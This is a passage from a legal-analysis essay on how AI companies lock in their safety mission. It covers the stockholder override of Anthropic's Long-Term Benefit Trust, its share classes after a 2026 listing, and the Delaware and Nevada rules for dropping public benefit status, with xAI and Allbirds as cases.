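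Stockholders who cared about safety could bring the opposite claim, that the trustees had neglected the mission, if they owned enough stock and had held it for long enough. The required holding period probably stops activist investors from buying a stake just to sue, but it would also stop new safety-minded investors from suing. Members of the public cannot sue under the enforcement clause. The clause is therefore a weak substitute for an override and a weak safeguard against trustees who do nothing.

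### Whether stockholders should have an override

Fried and Reiter think the override is the best feature of Anthropic's design. They worry that unaccountable guardians may do too much, partly because a company can't reward guardians for success when nobody can measure "the long-term benefit of humanity" the way accountants measure profit. They give two examples. The directors of Ben & Jerry's fought their parent company and ended up with the outcome they had opposed. OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and most of them lost their own seats. Investors could not remove the guardians at either company.

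Fried and Reiter argue that an override works mainly as a threat. Trustees who know that a supermajority can remove them will avoid anything that nearly all stockholders would strongly oppose. Investors are unlikely to use the override when humanity is really at risk, because most of them would not want the trust's directors to stop, and any who did would have to fear public criticism and government intervention. Fried and Reiter therefore expect investors to use it chiefly against trustees who behave unreasonably. Interviewed by Gioino (2026) for the Fortune article *Harvard Law*, Fried said that trustees can push the company in a direction but "can't go too far".

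Stein-Perlman expects the same behaviour from the trustees but draws the opposite conclusion. If stockholders can abolish the trust, that threat may keep the trustees from doing anything stockholders dislike, even without a vote. The trust could then be powerless while appearing to work well. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that partial insulation makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they warn regulators that a kill switch would "substantially degrade" guardians' ability to protect society.

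The remaining dispute is whether investors can tell necessary caution from excessive caution. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a new model for six months because some tests suggest that it could help people build weapons. Other tests show no sign of this, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. An investor who believes the first tests will accept the delay. One who thinks those tests were badly designed will think the directors are wasting billions of dollars and will feel no shame about removing them. Fried and Reiter's argument is convincing when the danger is obvious, but in that case the directors hardly need the trust's support. Anthropic created the trust for extreme events, and the evidence before such an event will often be mixed, as it is in this example.

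Fried and Reiter give two answers to this. First, a delay at a single company may achieve little, since companies without guardians will rush to take the business it gives up. Second, unchecked guardians are also most likely to misjudge the situation and damage their own cause when there is uncertainty. The size of the required majority helps their argument. With an 85% threshold, anyone with just over 15% of the votes can save the trust, so an ordinary disagreement over a release date shouldn't be enough to end it. They note that co-founders willing to give up some profit could make the override difficult or even impossible for other investors to use, although new share sales would probably dilute the co-founders' stake.

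That defence works only if such a bloc exists, which is why Stein-Perlman kept asking who held the votes. He accepted that others might need power over the trust, in case it collapsed or acted illegitimately, or simply to satisfy investors. He objected to the secrecy, and proposed that Anthropic publish the trust agreement or at least let an outside reader inspect it and report any serious problems. He also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the terms would look bad. That inference was weak, because companies keep many harmless contracts private, and he later came to think, tentatively, that the charter's thresholds were very reasonable. His request was still fair, because Anthropic was presenting the trust to the public as a safeguard and the public couldn't check how easily stockholders could remove it.

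There is not yet enough evidence to decide between the two sides. Nobody has reported an attempt to use the override, and Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure was untested. The company has also avoided a public conflict between investors and guardians, but Fried and Reiter admit that they don't know whether the override is the reason. Other possible reasons are that the company is young, that its guardians have less power than OpenAI's, and that the people involved may get along. The comparison with OpenAI has another weakness. OpenAI had no stockholder override, but its directors still gave way after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

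Trustees can also lose their independence without any threat from stockholders. In August 2026 one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that he had favoured the company as a trustee, but trustees who may later want a job there have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, whatever the voting threshold for overriding the trust. Cuéllar's seat was still empty in late October. The listing papers that Anthropic filed that month also set out new classes of shares for the founders and employees. Two days after the filing, and before the listing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the papers that the two groups together would be able to overrule the trust.

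## Reading Anthropic's control structure after its 2026 listing

Mowshowitz drew that conclusion from documents that Anthropic had kept private until October 2026. They largely answer Stein-Perlman's question about who holds the votes. The answer changed when the listing closed on 20 November, because the company's new share classes took effect around then.

Rijo counts 33 exhibits to the registration statement. The most relevant to control are the charter and bylaws (Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5), the trust agreement (99.1), the founders' agreement (99.2), a stockholders' agreement, and two proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two charities. Readers should first check which charter they have open. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites Exhibit 3.1 for Anthropic's private-company charter, which the listing replaced.

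Anthropic describes each share class's voting rights on the cover of its registration statement. We take the rules for a split among the founders, the end of their special share and the employees' vote from press accounts, which are shorter and less exact than the contracts. Only Exhibit 99.1 and the new charter are reliable sources for the current override threshold, since the 75% and 85% thresholds in earlier charters may no longer apply after the listing. We treat the threshold as unknown and use several values in the worked cases below.

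### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
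| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class F and Class T shares therefore carry power over different votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding their voting power together as if both were percentages of one total.

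Anthropic says the trust's directors are a majority of the *authorized* board, meaning all seats, filled or empty. That wording seems to avoid one of the drafting errors listed earlier. If stockholders enlarged the board from seven seats to nine, the trust should be entitled to five seats.

About a third of Anthropic's stock is Class N, which carries no general votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both through Class N, according to Zinner, who cites the final prospectus. Those figures predate a small dilution from extra shares sold in the listing. (Amazon's stake is above the 12% cap that Rijo found in an exhibit, so the cap presumably uses a different total or covers only some of Amazon's shares.) Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds about another 5%, also as Class N (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,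 Elon Musk*). Seven technology companies, including Google, bought more Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

Class N holders keep the class votes that Delaware law guarantees, but those votes give them no say over the trust or the mission. Their shares generally convert to Class A if they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer could have votes that the seller lacked.

Suppliers also have influence through their contracts, which Zinner points out govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

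### How the founders' share works

Anthropic defines the Class F share's votes as 50.1% of the total, so they grow whenever the company issues Class A stock. If Class A holders have V votes, the Class F share has V × 50.1/49.9, or slightly more than V. When the company sells another billion Class A shares, the founders' single share gains about a billion votes. Funding rounds therefore cannot end the founders' majority, whereas enough of them would have ended the veto held by Tern's founders.

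The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each by Lichtenberg's account, or 1.7 billion together. He puts the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. If a third of those have no vote, the founders hold about a seventh of the Class A stock, which would raise their share of general votes from 50.1% to about 57%. On the same rough figures, the 1.127 billion Class A shares sold in the listing carry just under 5% of general votes (Anthropic, 2026, for the number of shares sold).

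The Class F share alone carries enough votes to meet the default majority for a charter amendment. Anthropic warned investors, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some requirements, including having a majority of independent directors.

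The founders' voting power no longer depends much on how much stock they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If all seven did so, they would own about 2% of the company and still control half the general vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted.

The founders hold their votes as a group, through a company. Popular AI lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Those who remain in the company decide by majority how it votes. Without a majority, the company must generally split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

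Suppose the founders are deadlocked and 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal. The founders' company then casts 60% of its own 50.1% in favour too. The overall result is still 60%, so in effect the Class A holders alone decide the matter.

This rule makes a split among the founders more dangerous for the mission than it may appear. If the board proposed a weaker purpose clause, and three founders supported it, three opposed it and one abstained, the three opponents would not have blocked it. If the Class A holders favoured the change, most of the founders' votes would go towards passing it. Founders need a majority among themselves to defend the clause as well as to weaken it.

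The rule may also make high thresholds easier to reach. If the founders' company copies the proportions among votes cast, its 50.1% is always voted in full, even when many Class A holders don't vote. With 80% turnout among Class A holders, meeting a 75% threshold would then take 83% of the Class A votes cast, instead of the 94% needed if the company also copied absences. A drafter who wants deadlock to preserve the status quo should require the founders' company to vote no on changes to the lock, or at least to copy absences along with votes.

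### When the founders' share expires

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority: four of seven, three of five, then two of three. Just before the share expires, two people could control half the general votes of one of the world's most valuable companies. The majority rule doesn't favour the two most devoted to the company's mission over the two who most wanted to run it.

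Unless the charter or the founders' agreement suspends the share's votes during the 90 days, one or two remaining founders would have time for a last vote on anything the board had proposed, because a stockholder meeting may need only 10 days' notice. The period makes sense if it gives the founders time to deal with a sudden death or departure. A drafter could keep that benefit and still suspend the votes until the company has three founders again.

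### Who fills the seventh seat

The listing changed who elects the minority of the board. Under the charter that "Loops" examines, common stockholders elected two of these directors and holders of voting preferred stock elected one. Now investors have no dedicated seat. The general vote elects all three directors, and the founders' company can decide those elections alone.

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but Zinner reports that one of the four needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, the same number as the founders, and control of the board may depend on the seventh.

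Employees seem to have a role in filling the trust's fourth seat. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". Both descriptions fit a procedure in which the trust picks someone for that seat, the holder of the approval right objects, and the employees settle the dispute. This reconstruction is plausible but needs checking against the charter, including who may object, how many candidates they may reject, and whether each employee has one vote.

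Suppose the founders' company holds the approval right, the trustees choose a safety researcher for the seventh seat, and the founders object. If the employees side with the trustees, the trust has its four directors. If the employees side with the founders, the trustees must find someone the founders or employees will accept. That person would still formally be the trustees' choice, but the trustees could no longer count on a board majority for a decision that both other groups disliked.

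The vacancy may matter more than who eventually fills the seat. If the chief executive's power to break a tied board vote survived the listing, an objection that kept the seventh seat vacant would leave three directors on each side and give Dario Amodei the deciding vote. A long vacancy is a real risk, because the trust had already gone months without replacing Kreps. A drafter can remove that risk by letting the previous director, or the disputed candidate, serve until the employees have voted.

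Employees are a reasonable choice of referee. They know more about the company's conduct than public stockholders do, and their Class E shares have no economic value. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose these shares, which keeps rivals' staff out of the vote. But the company's managers decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, and many employees also own ordinary stock. Anthropic's staff may be more willing to oppose their chief executive than OpenAI's were in 2023, although nobody has tested that yet.

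### Who must agree to each change

The four questions from Tern's case give different answers depending on which part of the lock someone wants to change.

| Change | Who must agree | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the trust's directors | The trust | Whether other stockholders can remove a director for misconduct |
| Take away the trust's right to elect directors | The board, holders of a majority of general votes, and the trust | Any higher thresholds or employee vote in the charter |
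| Replace the trustees or end the trust without their consent | The stockholders named in the override | The threshold in the trust agreement, and whether Classes F and E count |
| Change the company's purpose | The board and holders of a majority of general votes | Any separate vote for the trust or the employees |

Drafters could miss a small gap in the rules on removing directors for misconduct. When one class elects a director, Delaware's statute reserves removal *without* cause to that class, but does not clearly reserve removal *for* cause. The founders might therefore be able to use their general votes to remove one of the trust's directors if they could prove serious wrongdoing, which would not include a disagreement over a release date.

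The trust's class vote still protects its right to elect directors. The founders and public shareholders cannot remove that right by amending the charter, however large their majority, so they would need to use the override in the trust agreement.

The purpose clause looks weaker. According to the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, Class T has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Unless the charter adds a special vote, four directors could propose a new purpose and the founders could approve it alone. The trust would have to rely on its directors to block the proposal, and the founders' three directors would need only one of them to join. The purpose might be among the "specified protections" on which employees vote, in which case their consent would be needed as well as the board's and the founders'.

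Anthropic has reworded its purpose before. Willison (2026) compared versions of the charter and found that the earliest, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is arguably closer to the founders' concern with catastrophic risk, but the revision shows that the company's most basic commitment can change without much public notice.

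### If the founders are united

In another version of the disagreement described earlier, the trust's directors want to delay a new model for six months after mixed test results, but all seven founders want to release it now.

Stockholders do not decide when to release a model, so the founders' majority of general votes does not give them that power. But two of the founders run the company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a decision. The trustees cannot step in themselves because, as Popular AI notes, the registration statement denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Their directors would have to instruct the chief executive to wait, and be ready to replace him if he refused.

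Winning one more vote on the board would be easier for the founders than ending the trust. They could persuade one of the trust's four directors, or wait until the seventh seat is open and hope that the employees back them. With four of the seven directors, they could release the model and leave the trust in place.

The override is harder. If it counts all general votes together, the founders hold about 57% and must get the additional votes they need from other Class A holders. If it excludes the Class F share, they hold only about 14%. The table shows the share of all *other* Class A votes they would need.

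| Override threshold | If Class F counts | If Class F does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half | None | 42% |
| 75% | 42% | 71% |
| 85% | 65% | 83% |

Mowshowitz's claim can also be tested against these figures. At an 85% threshold with Class F counted, the founders would be about 28 percentage points short. Employees could make up the difference only if they held more than half of all Class A shares, or more than a third at a 75% threshold. Either is very unlikely after so many rounds of outside investment. So if founders and employees can overrule the trust by themselves, it is almost certainly not through the old pooled thresholds.

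Two other explanations are possible. The new documents may let the founders' company and the Class E holders approve an override as separate groups, without a supermajority of public stockholders. The two groups could then replace the trustees, and the strongest reading of Mowshowitz's claim would be correct. Alternatively, the employees' power may be limited to the disputed board seat. In that case, the founders could outvote the trust's directors with the employees' help but would have no power over the trust itself.

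The first explanation fits his wording better, and he wrote it after a close reading of the filing. Stokel-Walker's description fits that explanation slightly less well, because he writes that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from a variety of parties, which could mean two groups but suggests more. It is safest to treat the founders and employees as the coalition most likely to be able to end the trust, and to check Exhibit 99.1 for anyone else whose consent they need.

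Under any version of the override that counts the Class F share or requires its separate consent, outside investors cannot override the trust if the founders all oppose it. This strengthens the lock considerably, because new share sales could have diluted the founders' old veto. Investors who dislike a delay must now win over the founders first. Fried and Reiter valued the override because it made trustees answerable to investors, but after the listing the trustees probably have more reason to worry about the people who run the company than about investors.

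The trust is meant to check the founders, but it is almost invulnerable to outside pressure only while they and the trustees agree. It is weakest if they come to disagree, because the founders already have half the general votes, three board seats and day-to-day control, and would need only the employees' support to prevail.

### After the founders' share expires

If five founders have left the founders' company and 90 days have passed, the Class F share is gone. Class A holders then elect three directors, with one vote per share, and the trust still elects four.

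Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, and the split of board seats supports this as long as the trust can fill the board's seventh seat. The trust would then have four directors, more than any other single group could have. Even an investor who bought a majority of the Class A stock would gain only three seats.

An override would also become harder in practice if it still required a high share of all outstanding votes, because shares that weren't voted would count against it. But no one would have a guaranteed veto any more. If the founders had given away 80% of their stock, together they would hold about 3% of the Class A votes. Dario Amodei might control more if other charities gave him proxies like the two already filed.

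Sales of Class N stock could shift the balance of votes further. If Amazon and Google sold their whole stakes to unaffiliated buyers, shares making up another 28% of the company would gain votes. A group of mission-minded stockholders with 16% of the Class A votes, just enough to block an override that needs 85%, would drop to about 11% even if it sold nothing. The buyers might be index funds that rarely vote against management, or hedge funds that bought the stock because they wanted to remove the trust.

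The purpose clause has two protections, and it would lose one when the founders' share expires. Until then, the founders control half the general vote and can block any amendment to the clause. Afterward, the trust's directors and an ordinary majority of Class A votes could amend it together, unless the charter requires more. The trustees could replace a director who proposed a bad change, but nobody would be left to stop the trustees if they made the mistake themselves.

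A drafter must also decide what happens to powers that refer to the expired share. If an override needs the consent of the founders' company, the share's expiry might make the trust impossible to override or leave the decision to the remaining voters. The same problem arises if the founders hold the approval right over the seventh director. Either outcome could be sensible, but the documents should state which applies so that no court has to guess after the founders have gone.

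### What scholars made of the listing

Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among the most interesting governance experiments he had seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

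The trustees' power to choose their own successors reduces that doubt somewhat. Zinner reports that they decide by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and that they may renew their terms without limit. Two of the four serving in November had joined that year, Ben Bernanke in June and Christopher Stubbs in October. The influence the founders gained by selecting the original trustees should fade as replacements continue. But if the committee learns of each candidate in advance, it can object privately even without a veto.

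A separate concern is that none of the trustees made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic says it wants people who know AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Bernanke once led the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This gap may be acceptable while founders who built the technology share control with the trust, but it would matter more after the Class F share expires.

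Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also worried about an echo chamber in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. She was speaking about AI companies in general, but her concern is relevant to the employees' vote. If Anthropic's founders and staff are equally convinced that the world needs their next model, the employees will be a poor check on the founders, even if they all vote in good faith.

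Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, asked Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies companies with unequal voting rights, what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The share classes are part of the answer because they keep control away from the investors most likely to press for profit. They do much less about the founders' own ambitions, or their belief that Anthropic must keep up with its rivals to have any influence on how AI develops.

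## Checking whether public benefit status can be dropped

The board and stockholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can escape its purpose without rewriting it, by giving up public benefit status and becoming an ordinary corporation. In Delaware, this takes no more votes than most other charter amendments, unless the charter requires more.

Public benefit status consists of a few charter provisions and the duties attached to them. The Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to identify a specific public benefit in its statement of purpose and to identify the company as a PBC in its heading. An amendment that deletes those provisions ends the directors' balancing duty and the company's duties to report every two years and to mention its status in every notice of a stockholder meeting.

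The directors who propose that amendment still run a PBC when they vote, so the balancing duty presumably covers the decision to drop public benefit status. The duty is easy to meet, and an informed and disinterested board would probably satisfy it if it thought the company needed more freedom to raise money.

### How Delaware lowered the vote

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* created the PBC in 2013. It required a company to get approval from two thirds of every class of stock, "whether voting or non-voting", before deleting or amending its public benefit. An existing company needed approval from 90% of every class to become a PBC, and stockholders who had not supported the change could have a court set a fair price for their shares. Stockholders who objected to giving up PBC status had no such right. The legislature seems to have worried more about companies imposing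 a mission on unwilling investors than about companies dropping one.

By 2019, Delaware no longer required separate class votes. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required approval from two thirds of the stock entitled to vote, both to become a public benefit corporation and to stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered both thresholds to a majority from July 2020.

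| | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to leave | Do non-voting shares count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, 2013 | 90% of every class | Two thirds of every class | Yes |
| Delaware, 2019 | Two thirds of stock entitled to vote | Two thirds of stock entitled to vote | No |
| Delaware, since July 2020 | Majority of outstanding votes | Majority of outstanding votes | No |
| Nevada | Two thirds of every class | Two thirds of every class | Yes |

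The repeal also lets a company use an ordinary majority to weaken its named benefit or any charter promise to publish benefit reports or meet an outside standard. The old rule covered amendments to those provisions, as the deleted text printed in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* shows. The bill's synopsis mentions only companies that enter or leave the status.

The lower vote requirement makes public benefit status easier to drop, and therefore a poor mission lock, but there is a reasonable case for it. A board may be readier to adopt a status that it can later reverse, and Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) presents the change as part of what makes Delaware welcoming to public benefit corporations.

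For a company with a guardian, losing the class vote matters more than the drop from two thirds to a majority. Tern's independent panel holds the only share of its class, so under the 2013 rule it could have vetoed Tern's exit without any special wording in the charter. Anthropic's trust, with its single Class T share, would have had the same veto. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, could also have blocked its exit, because each owns roughly two fifths of its non-voting Class N stock and the rule required two thirds of each class. A supplier might trade its consent for better contract terms. Today's statute gives neither the trust nor the suppliers a separate vote on dropping public benefit status.

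### Nevada's rule

Nevada, which calls its version a benefit corporation, still requires the two-thirds vote that Delaware abandoned. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, a company can drop that status only if two thirds of every class and series approve, including shares that otherwise have no vote. Changing a specific public benefit requires the same vote. The company's articles, Nevada's name for a charter, may raise the threshold but not lower it.

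On paper, Nevada's rule is a much better default for a mission lock, because a guardian with one special share gets a veto even if nobody drafted one. But a Nevada benefit corporation only has to pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. It need not name a specific benefit, so founders who care about AI safety have to write that in themselves.

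### Setting a higher bar in the charter

A Delaware company can restore the old protection in its charter, because section 102(b)(4) of the statute allows a higher voting threshold for any corporate action. The charter could again require approval by two thirds of every class, or it could require 75% of all votes plus the guardian's consent.

The supermajority clause has to cover every provision that makes the company a PBC. Tern's charter requires 75% of the votes for "any change to the purpose". Suppose the investors and employees, who hold 5.5 million of the 10 million votes, propose to delete only the heading that calls Tern a PBC. If the board supports the proposal, they could argue that a simple majority is enough because the heading isn't the purpose. Tern would keep its stated purpose of safe AI, but its directors might no longer have any statutory duty to balance that purpose against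 profit. The founders could answer that the two provisions depend on each other, so the 75% requirement covers both, and they might win. But Delaware courts apply majority rule when a supermajority clause is unclear, as National Intergroup's case showed.

A drafter can avoid the argument by using the statute's own term. Section 362 defines "public benefit provisions" as all the charter provisions contemplated by the PBC subchapter, including the heading. The charter can apply the high threshold to "any amendment, repeal or waiver of the public benefit provisions" and also name the purpose clause.

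### Certification as a B Corp is something else

PBC status is different from being a Certified B Corporation, or B Corp, though people often confuse the two. The B Corp label is a private certification that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and B Lab can withdraw it if a company stops meeting them. Certification does not change directors' legal duties or give B Lab a vote on the company's charter.

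A company can be a certified B Corp without being a public benefit corporation (PBC), or a PBC without being certified. In 2016 Laureate Education, a Delaware PBC that runs universities, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that certification was independent of the benefit assessment Delaware requires. It added that its charter did not and would not commit it to an outside standard. The heading of the latest charter on file with the state shows whether a company is a PBC, which the B Corp logo does not.

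### How xAI left without anyone noticing

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, first reported that it had become a benefit corporation like its rivals. According to The Decoder, the Nevada company's aim was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This wording closely follows the statute's definition of general public benefit and could apply equally well to a company in any industry.

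xAI was a public benefit corporation for about a year. It had ended that status by May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes a 2025 CNBC investigation of state records. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations.

To drop its public benefit status lawfully, xAI needed approval from holders of two thirds of each class and series of its stock. If outside investors already held preferred shares, they could have blocked the change as a class and evidently didn't. xAI was private and did not have to publish the vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected. The high threshold did not preserve the status. A class vote protects the mission only if some class belongs to people who want to keep it, and there is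 no sign that xAI had a guardian like Anthropic's trust.

Nevada's benefit corporation chapter also did not require xAI to tell the public that it had dropped its benefit status. The amendment goes into the state's records, where anyone can find it, but few people look. The one routine sign would have been a missing annual report. Nevada benefit corporations must send stockholders a report within 120 days of the end of the fiscal year and post it on their website if they have one. If xAI used the calendar year, its report on 2024 would have been due at the end of April 2025. But outsiders could not have told from a missing report whether xAI had dropped the status or was just late.

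Once xAI dropped its public benefit status, its directors no longer had to consider how their decisions affected workers, customers, communities and the environment. The company no longer had to produce the annual report, and no one could bring the special lawsuit for enforcing the public benefit. xAI's later mergers were also not subject to the rule that two thirds of every class must approve a merger that ends benefit status.

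The public lost only limited protections when xAI dropped the status. Nevada directors don't have to give any of those interests priority unless the company has said that it will, and they owe no damages for failing to pursue the benefit. Contrary to The Decoder's account, the statute also lets a company do its own yearly assessment, without an audit, as long as it follows an outside standard. Still, xAI would have had to make written claims about its effect on society every year, and critics could have tested them.

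### Two listed companies

Allbirds, a shoe company and Delaware PBC, publicly made the same decision to drop its PBC status. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its loss-making shoe business, and in April it announced a plan to buy AI chips and rent them out. Fortune (2026) noted that Allbirds had no experience in that field. The public benefit in its charter was environmental conservation, and Allbirds' *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) explained that the new business would be "less focused" on it. The board also cited the effect of PBC status on "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives".

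Allbirds' amendment needed two thirds of all outstanding votes, more than the majority the statute requires. Its *Form 8-K* (2026) reports 26,898,660 votes for, 28,038 against and 8,315 abstentions at the meeting on 3 June. About 85% of all outstanding votes were in favour, and about one in a thousand of those cast was against. The board kept the right to abandon the change before filing it.

The margin was due in large part to the share structure. Allbirds' Class B shares carried ten votes each and made up 29% of the shares but 80% of the votes, so their holders could reach the required two thirds without any Class A votes. If all of them voted yes, holders of only 24% of the Class A shares supported the amendment, and most of the rest didn't vote. In that case, the amendment would have failed under Delaware's 2013 rule, which required two thirds of each class.

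Stockholders and the press knew about the proposal weeks before the vote because of federal disclosure rules for listed companies. Delaware's PBC provisions don't require public notice when a company drops its public benefit status. An AI company that has listed its shares, as Anthropic has, could not drop the status as quietly as xAI did.

Laureate Education, by contrast, appears to have kept its public benefit status nine years after going public. CSRwire's *First Benefit Corporation Goes Public* (2017) reports that the listing raised $490 million. Laureate's *2025 Annual Report* still warns investors that its public benefit purpose may hurt its financial results. Shareholders' business at the May 2026 meeting included executive pay, the auditor and a staff incentive plan, and there is no sign of a vote to drop the status. Perhaps the status has done Laureate little harm, because a university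 company that serves its students well is also doing what its investors want. An AI developer may face a harder choice between its public benefit purpose and its investors' interests.

### Who can sue while the status lasts

Section 367 sets the ownership test that Tern's stockholders would face, which is 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The 2013 version let holders who met the test bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf, and did not mention other kinds. Since 2020 the limit has applied to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", so a small stockholder cannot avoid it by suing in their own name.

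Listing a very valuable company lets smaller shareholders meet this test. Anthropic's listing price was about $72 a share, based on the money it raised and the number of shares it sold. At that price, 2% of the company is worth roughly $24 billion, while $2 million buys about 28,000 shares. Before the listing, only the largest holders or an alliance of smaller ones could have sued, but now a charity or a wealthy individual could. The trust, like Tern's panel, still can't sue alone.

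Lawsuits appear to be very rare, although nobody seems to have published a count. No well-known Delaware decision holds that a PBC's directors struck the wrong balance. The ownership test partly explains this, but a plaintiff who passes it must still show that the directors failed the statute's lenient standard, which an informed and disinterested decision nearly always meets. A director's own shares don't normally count as a conflict, so a founder with billions in stock can decide how much weight profit should get and still qualify as disinterested.

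A plaintiff who wins may also recover no money. Most Delaware charters excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but they cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance the required interests is neither of these if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter says otherwise. A plaintiff could still ask the court to stop a decision. A charter could also expose directors to damages for neglecting the mission, but cautious people might then refuse to serve on the board.

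Nevada lets more people sue. A holder of 2% of a single class of stock can sue, and so can any director. The articles or bylaws may also authorize somebody else, such as an independent safety panel that owns no stock. The court cannot award damages against the company for failing to create a public benefit, but it can make anyone who broke the rules without justification pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

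### What the reports contain

Every two years, a Delaware PBC must issue a statement setting out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The board therefore chooses the standards and judges the company against them. An AI company could measure its benefit to humanity by the number of people who use its products and report progress whenever that number grew. A company that dropped PBC status within two years of adopting it might never have to report.

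Many other states require more than Delaware does. Goodwin lists outside evaluations, a director or officer responsible for the benefit, and annual public reports, all of which Delaware leaves optional. A Delaware company can commit in its charter or bylaws to publishing reports annually and using an outside standard. The charter is safer, because the board can often change bylaws alone. Allbirds' directors, for instance, could remove the PBC references from its bylaws without a stockholder vote.

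### The shield for cautious directors

Defenders of PBC status can accept most of this and still think the status worth having. They see its main use as protecting directors who choose safety over profit, and weak enforcement as part of that protection. An investor who sues because directors gave the mission *too much* weight is also trying to enforce the balance, so the same ownership test and lenient standard apply. If Anthropic's directors delayed a model for six months after worrying test results, a suit over lost revenue would be very hard to win.

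Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom, as Weiss argues, except when someone wants to buy the company. Allbirds told its stockholders that directors of a conventional corporation may then have a duty to maximize short-term stockholder value, whereas PBC directors must apply the balancing test to every sale. Suppose one bidder offers $120 a share for Tern and plans to disband its safety team, while another offers $100 and would keep the team. An ordinary board that had decided to sell for cash would probably have to take the $120. Tern's board could recommend the lower bid if it had studied both and had no conflict of interest.

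Directors can block an exit from PBC status by declining to propose it, but this protects the mission only if they want to use that power. Investors who dislike a cautious board can, if they have the votes, elect new directors who will propose an exit. At a company whose investors choose the whole board, the protection may last only until the next annual meeting. It is much stronger at Anthropic, where investors have no seats of their own to fill and the trust can replace most of the directors.

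## Checking mergers, reincorporation and changes of legal form

A company can lose everything its amendment clause protects, without changing the clause, by merging with another company or becoming a company of another state. Section 242, with its class votes and protected supermajorities, governs only charter amendments. Section 251 governs most mergers between Delaware corporations and section 266 governs conversions, and each has its own voting rules.

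Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, Delaware courts judge a transaction by the section of the corporate statute the company used, even if another section would have made the same result harder to reach. A stockholder can't defeat a merger by showing that the same change would have needed a class vote as an amendment. The doctrine makes deals predictable, but it means the drafter of a mission lock has to block each route separately.

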